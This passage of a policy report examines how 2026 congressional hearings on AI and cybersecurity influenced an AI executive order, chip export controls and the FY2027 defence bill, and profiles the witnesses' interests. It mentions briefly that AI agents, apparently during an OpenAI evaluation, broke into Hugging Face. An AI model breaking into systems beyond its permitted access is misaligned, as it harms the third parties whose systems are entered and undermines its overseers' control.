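The influence of private pressure is easier to trace. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the May draft of the order with the signed version. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model before other trusted partners received it, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, which looks like a compromise. The White House also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

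Lennett reports that Trump cancelled the May signing after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. None of the three testified at these hearings. According to Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models for* (2026), Trump told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China. The three men's objections reached him as he was deciding whether to sign. Most witnesses never get that chance, and in this case it probably mattered more than any testimony at the hearings.

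### Chip controls after the Nvidia scandal

Graham's request on chips matches later government action much more closely in timing and content. He asked Congress in December 2025 to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. In November 2026 members circulated new wording for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a related loophole, through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres.

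For most of the time in between, however, the government did the opposite. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200 to China.

Lau and colleagues trace the November push to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In their account, Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, then resigned. They write that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

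Testimony may still have helped a little. Members who want to act quickly in a scandal need ready-made proposals, and Graham had given them a leading American developer's public argument for export controls. But he was mostly addressing people who already opposed the chip sales. Without the scandal, his testimony would probably have had as little effect in November as in May.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

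Some of these requests could still become law through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 before this Congress ends in January. The House version would renew the 2015 act through 2035, and that provision is the closest to a witness's request.

It would also set up a programme to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department. The programme was already in the bill text released on 26 May, which MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* described. That was more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face and four months before Painter testified, so the programme was not a response to Painter, though it resembles one. It covers only the department's own development, purchase and use of AI, so OpenAI would not have had to report its July evaluation.

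Another provision would speed up security approval of AI models for the department's platforms. Plummer asked in December for wider access to AI security tools across government, and the provision could help military staff but not those in civilian agencies. MeriTalk's summaries of the bill mention neither guardrails for AI-written code nor a fund for open-source software, though they may leave out smaller provisions of such a large bill.

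The summer's witnesses had little time to influence the House text of the defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved it by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, after a 14-hour session (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). Cable, Meserole, Joyce and Guariglia testified to a different committee that same day. The full House passed the bill on 22 July, the day Gorman testified. Witnesses at these hearings spoke to committees on homeland security, oversight and commerce, but leaders of the armed services committees negotiate the final bill, so someone still has to pass the witnesses' requests on to them.

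The House passed the bill 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Josh Brecheen, one of the seven Republicans who voted against it, had co-chaired the hearing where Thanedar asked for the ten-year renewal. His vote is very little evidence of his view of the renewal section, because he was voting on the whole $1.15 trillion defence policy bill.

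The July motion to begin debate in the Senate failed with 50 votes to 46, ten short of the 60 it needed. The House text was generally friendlier to industry, while the Senate sometimes took what Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, called "a more rigid approach". Negotiators may therefore not accept every House provision on technology.

Legal 500 identified total defence spending as the hardest dispute in November, followed closely by Iran. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia, a senior member of the Armed Services Committee, expected the policy bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Whether companies get ten years of legal protection for sharing threat data may thus depend on a dispute over the defence budget, which cybersecurity witnesses could do little to influence.

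### Who testified and what they stood to gain

Seventeen witnesses had testified on AI and cybersecurity at the main hearings by 2 December, and four more were due on the 10th. The count includes only Gorman from the July hearing, which covered many other subjects.

| Type of witness | Testified | Due on 10 December | Interest in the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 3: Graham (Anthropic); Hansen and Joyce (Google) | 0 | Tests, access schemes and export controls affect them and their rivals |
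| Developers' industry body | 1: Meserole | 0 | Its six members would have to follow any new rules |
| Security companies and an investor | 5: Zervigon, Coates, Cable, Gaudette, Rubin | 2: Lee, O'Mara | Stricter security requirements could bring them customers |
| Security industry group | 0 | 1: Bolton | Its members sell protection for industrial equipment |
| Model evaluators | 2: Painter, Hobbhahn | 0 | Testing and reporting rules could bring them work and access |
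| Policy and advocacy groups | 4: Guariglia, Chilson, Plummer, Leiserson | 1: Ibrahim | Success helps them with supporters and donors |
| Law professor and former White House adviser | 2: Ohm, Gorman | 0 | No obvious commercial interest |

Nine of the 17 witnesses came from AI developers, the developers' industry body, security companies or an investment firm. If the hearing on the 10th goes ahead, 12 of 21 will have come from business. A commercial interest does not make a request wrong, and security companies see more attacks than most people do. Cable's proposal for guardrails would probably help Corridor, but the fund he proposed for open-source software would mainly benefit maintainers and everyone who uses their code.

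Some witnesses wanted little from Congress. Joyce addressed the recommendations in her written statement to companies, for example asking public marketplaces for AI agents' add-on skills to scan each one for malicious code. Meserole declined to advocate specific measures, though he told policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels before creating new ones. That may be good advice, but it would also keep his own forum important, because the forum runs one of those channels.

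A witness's independence is easier to judge when the witness discloses funding. Guariglia wrote in his statement for the June hearing that the Electronic Frontier Foundation receives less than 5 percent of its funding from corporate sponsors and has more than 30,000 dues-paying members. His requests were also among the least welcome of any witness's, since both agencies and their suppliers would lose something from tighter limits on surveillance.

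Committees do not usually announce which party chose each witness. The House Homeland Security Committee's notice for the 10 December hearing lists all four witnesses without a party. Republican chairmen signed the November 2025 letters inviting Anthropic, Google and Quantum XChange but did not write to Coates then, so Democrats may have suggested him. In June, Democrats took up Guariglia's points more readily than Republicans did. That would fit a Democratic invitation, but members also borrow arguments from witnesses they did not choose.

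### Who was seldom heard

None of the 17 worked for a water company, a hospital or a town government, although witnesses repeatedly cited these as examples of places that needed help. Gaudette came closest, because Dragos protects industrial systems. But a utility's security vendor does not have to find the money for that protection, or decide who will watch the pumps while a technician installs a patch.

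Larger operators have ways to reach Congress besides hearings. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities were among the industries that pressed for renewal of the 2015 act. Their trade associations can write to a bill's negotiators without waiting for a hearing. A rural clinic may belong to an association too, but it then competes with much bigger members for attention.

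No open-source maintainer testified at these hearings either, and Cable gave most of the testimony on their behalf. If a maintainer such as Daniel Stenberg had told members why he objects to rewriting old code in Rust, they might still have wanted to fund rewrites, but they could have asked how much of the money should go to the people already maintaining the code.

Hugging Face did not testify about the break-in. Senators heard about it mainly from Painter, who knew the agents' behaviour well but could not speak for Hugging Face. The company's staff could have told them what the investigation cost and what an earlier warning would have been worth. Both figures would help Congress set a reporting deadline or a rule on damages.
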